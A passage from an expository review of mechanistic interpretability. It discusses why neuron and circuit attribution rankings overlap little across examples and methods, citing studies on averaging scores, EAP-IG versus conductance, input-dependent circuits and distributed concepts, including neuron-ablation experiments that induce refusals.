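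Averaging can also identify neurons that a consensus rule misses. Suppose a neuron scores 10 on a fifth of the examples and 0 on the rest. A rule that requires a high score on at least half the examples would exclude it, but its average of 2 may put it near the top of a ranking. The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for the last digit of a sum are probably an example. A neuron for sums ending in 1 should matter in only about a tenth of additions, even if its function is always the same.

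In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) added up neurons' scores over whole tasks and found that tasks of the same kind shared more high-scoring neurons than tasks of different kinds. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, which they grouped into language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 per cent of the neurons with positive scores. The average Jaccard index between two tasks' selected neurons was 0.129 within a group and 0.030 across groups.

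The difference was larger in the ablations, where Han and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons selected for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent when the two tasks belonged to the same group and by 2.5 per cent when they didn't. So neurons selected for one task can also matter for a related one, even though most of the neurons selected for the two tasks differ.

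This doesn't contradict the low consistency that Li and Subramani found. Summing scores keeps neurons that matter a lot on some examples, while a consensus rule removes them. Han and colleagues also used larger models than Li and Subramani, scored neurons only at the last position before the answer, and kept only problems that the models solved in both versions. Any of these choices could have made the rankings more consistent.

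### Noise, different inputs or distributed concepts?

Low overlap could mean that the scores are noisy, that the model uses different neurons for different inputs, or that the concept is spread over more neurons than any ranking includes. Researchers can test these explanations because each would lead to different results.

If noise is the cause, better scores or more data should increase the overlap. EAP-IG makes avoidable errors because it multiplies a unit's total change by an average gradient, even if the unit changed mostly where the gradient was high. Suppose an input x moves from 0 to 1. Unit 1 has activation x² and adds the square of its activation to the output, while unit 2 has activation x and adds 0.8 times its activation. Unit 1 contributes 1 to the output and unit 2 contributes 0.8, but EAP-IG scores them about 0.67 and 0.8, so it ranks them in the wrong order. Conductance weights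 each gradient by how much the unit changes at that point, which gives the correct scores of 1 and 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, proved that conductance always gets the order right for outputs of this kind, which are sums of separate branches. They also drew four samples of 1,000 examples from the same task and compared the circuits found in each. The circuits found with conductance overlapped with one another at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the instability comes from the method. These circuits consisted of connections between heads and MLP blocks, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to neurons.

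Better scores would not remove all the variation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that scores in GPT-2 Small vary between inputs even when researchers compute them from exact interventions. This variation, which the paper treats as a source of instability in circuits, reflects real differences in how the model responds, because exact effects contain no approximation error. Noise enters when researchers estimate an average from a limited sample. Cutting a ranking at a fixed size makes the problem worse, since a tiny change in score can move a unit in or out of the circuit.

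If different inputs use different neurons, similar inputs should share more of them. Wu and colleagues tested this with connections instead of neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sentences testing subject-verb agreement, built from several templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Random noise would not group the templates this way, so this is good evidence for real differences between inputs.

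Dai and colleagues filtered out neurons that appear for only some wordings of a fact, treating them as false positives. But a model may retrieve the same fact in different ways depending on the wording, in which case the filter would discard neurons needed for particular prompts.

Differences between inputs can't explain why EAP-IG and RelP disagree, because both methods scored the same examples. The remaining explanations are errors in the scores and concepts being spread over many neurons. Evidence for spread-out concepts comes from experiments that made language models refuse certain requests by setting selected neurons to zero. Different attribution methods picked largely separate sets of neurons, yet each set produced the refusals. In the same kind of test, some methods with very stable rankings were among the worst at finding neurons with the intended effect.

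These refusal experiments show that more than one set is sufficient to cause the behaviour, but the model may not use any of those sets when it refuses without intervention. Similarly, the direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network could change the output even though it didn't normally carry the signal.
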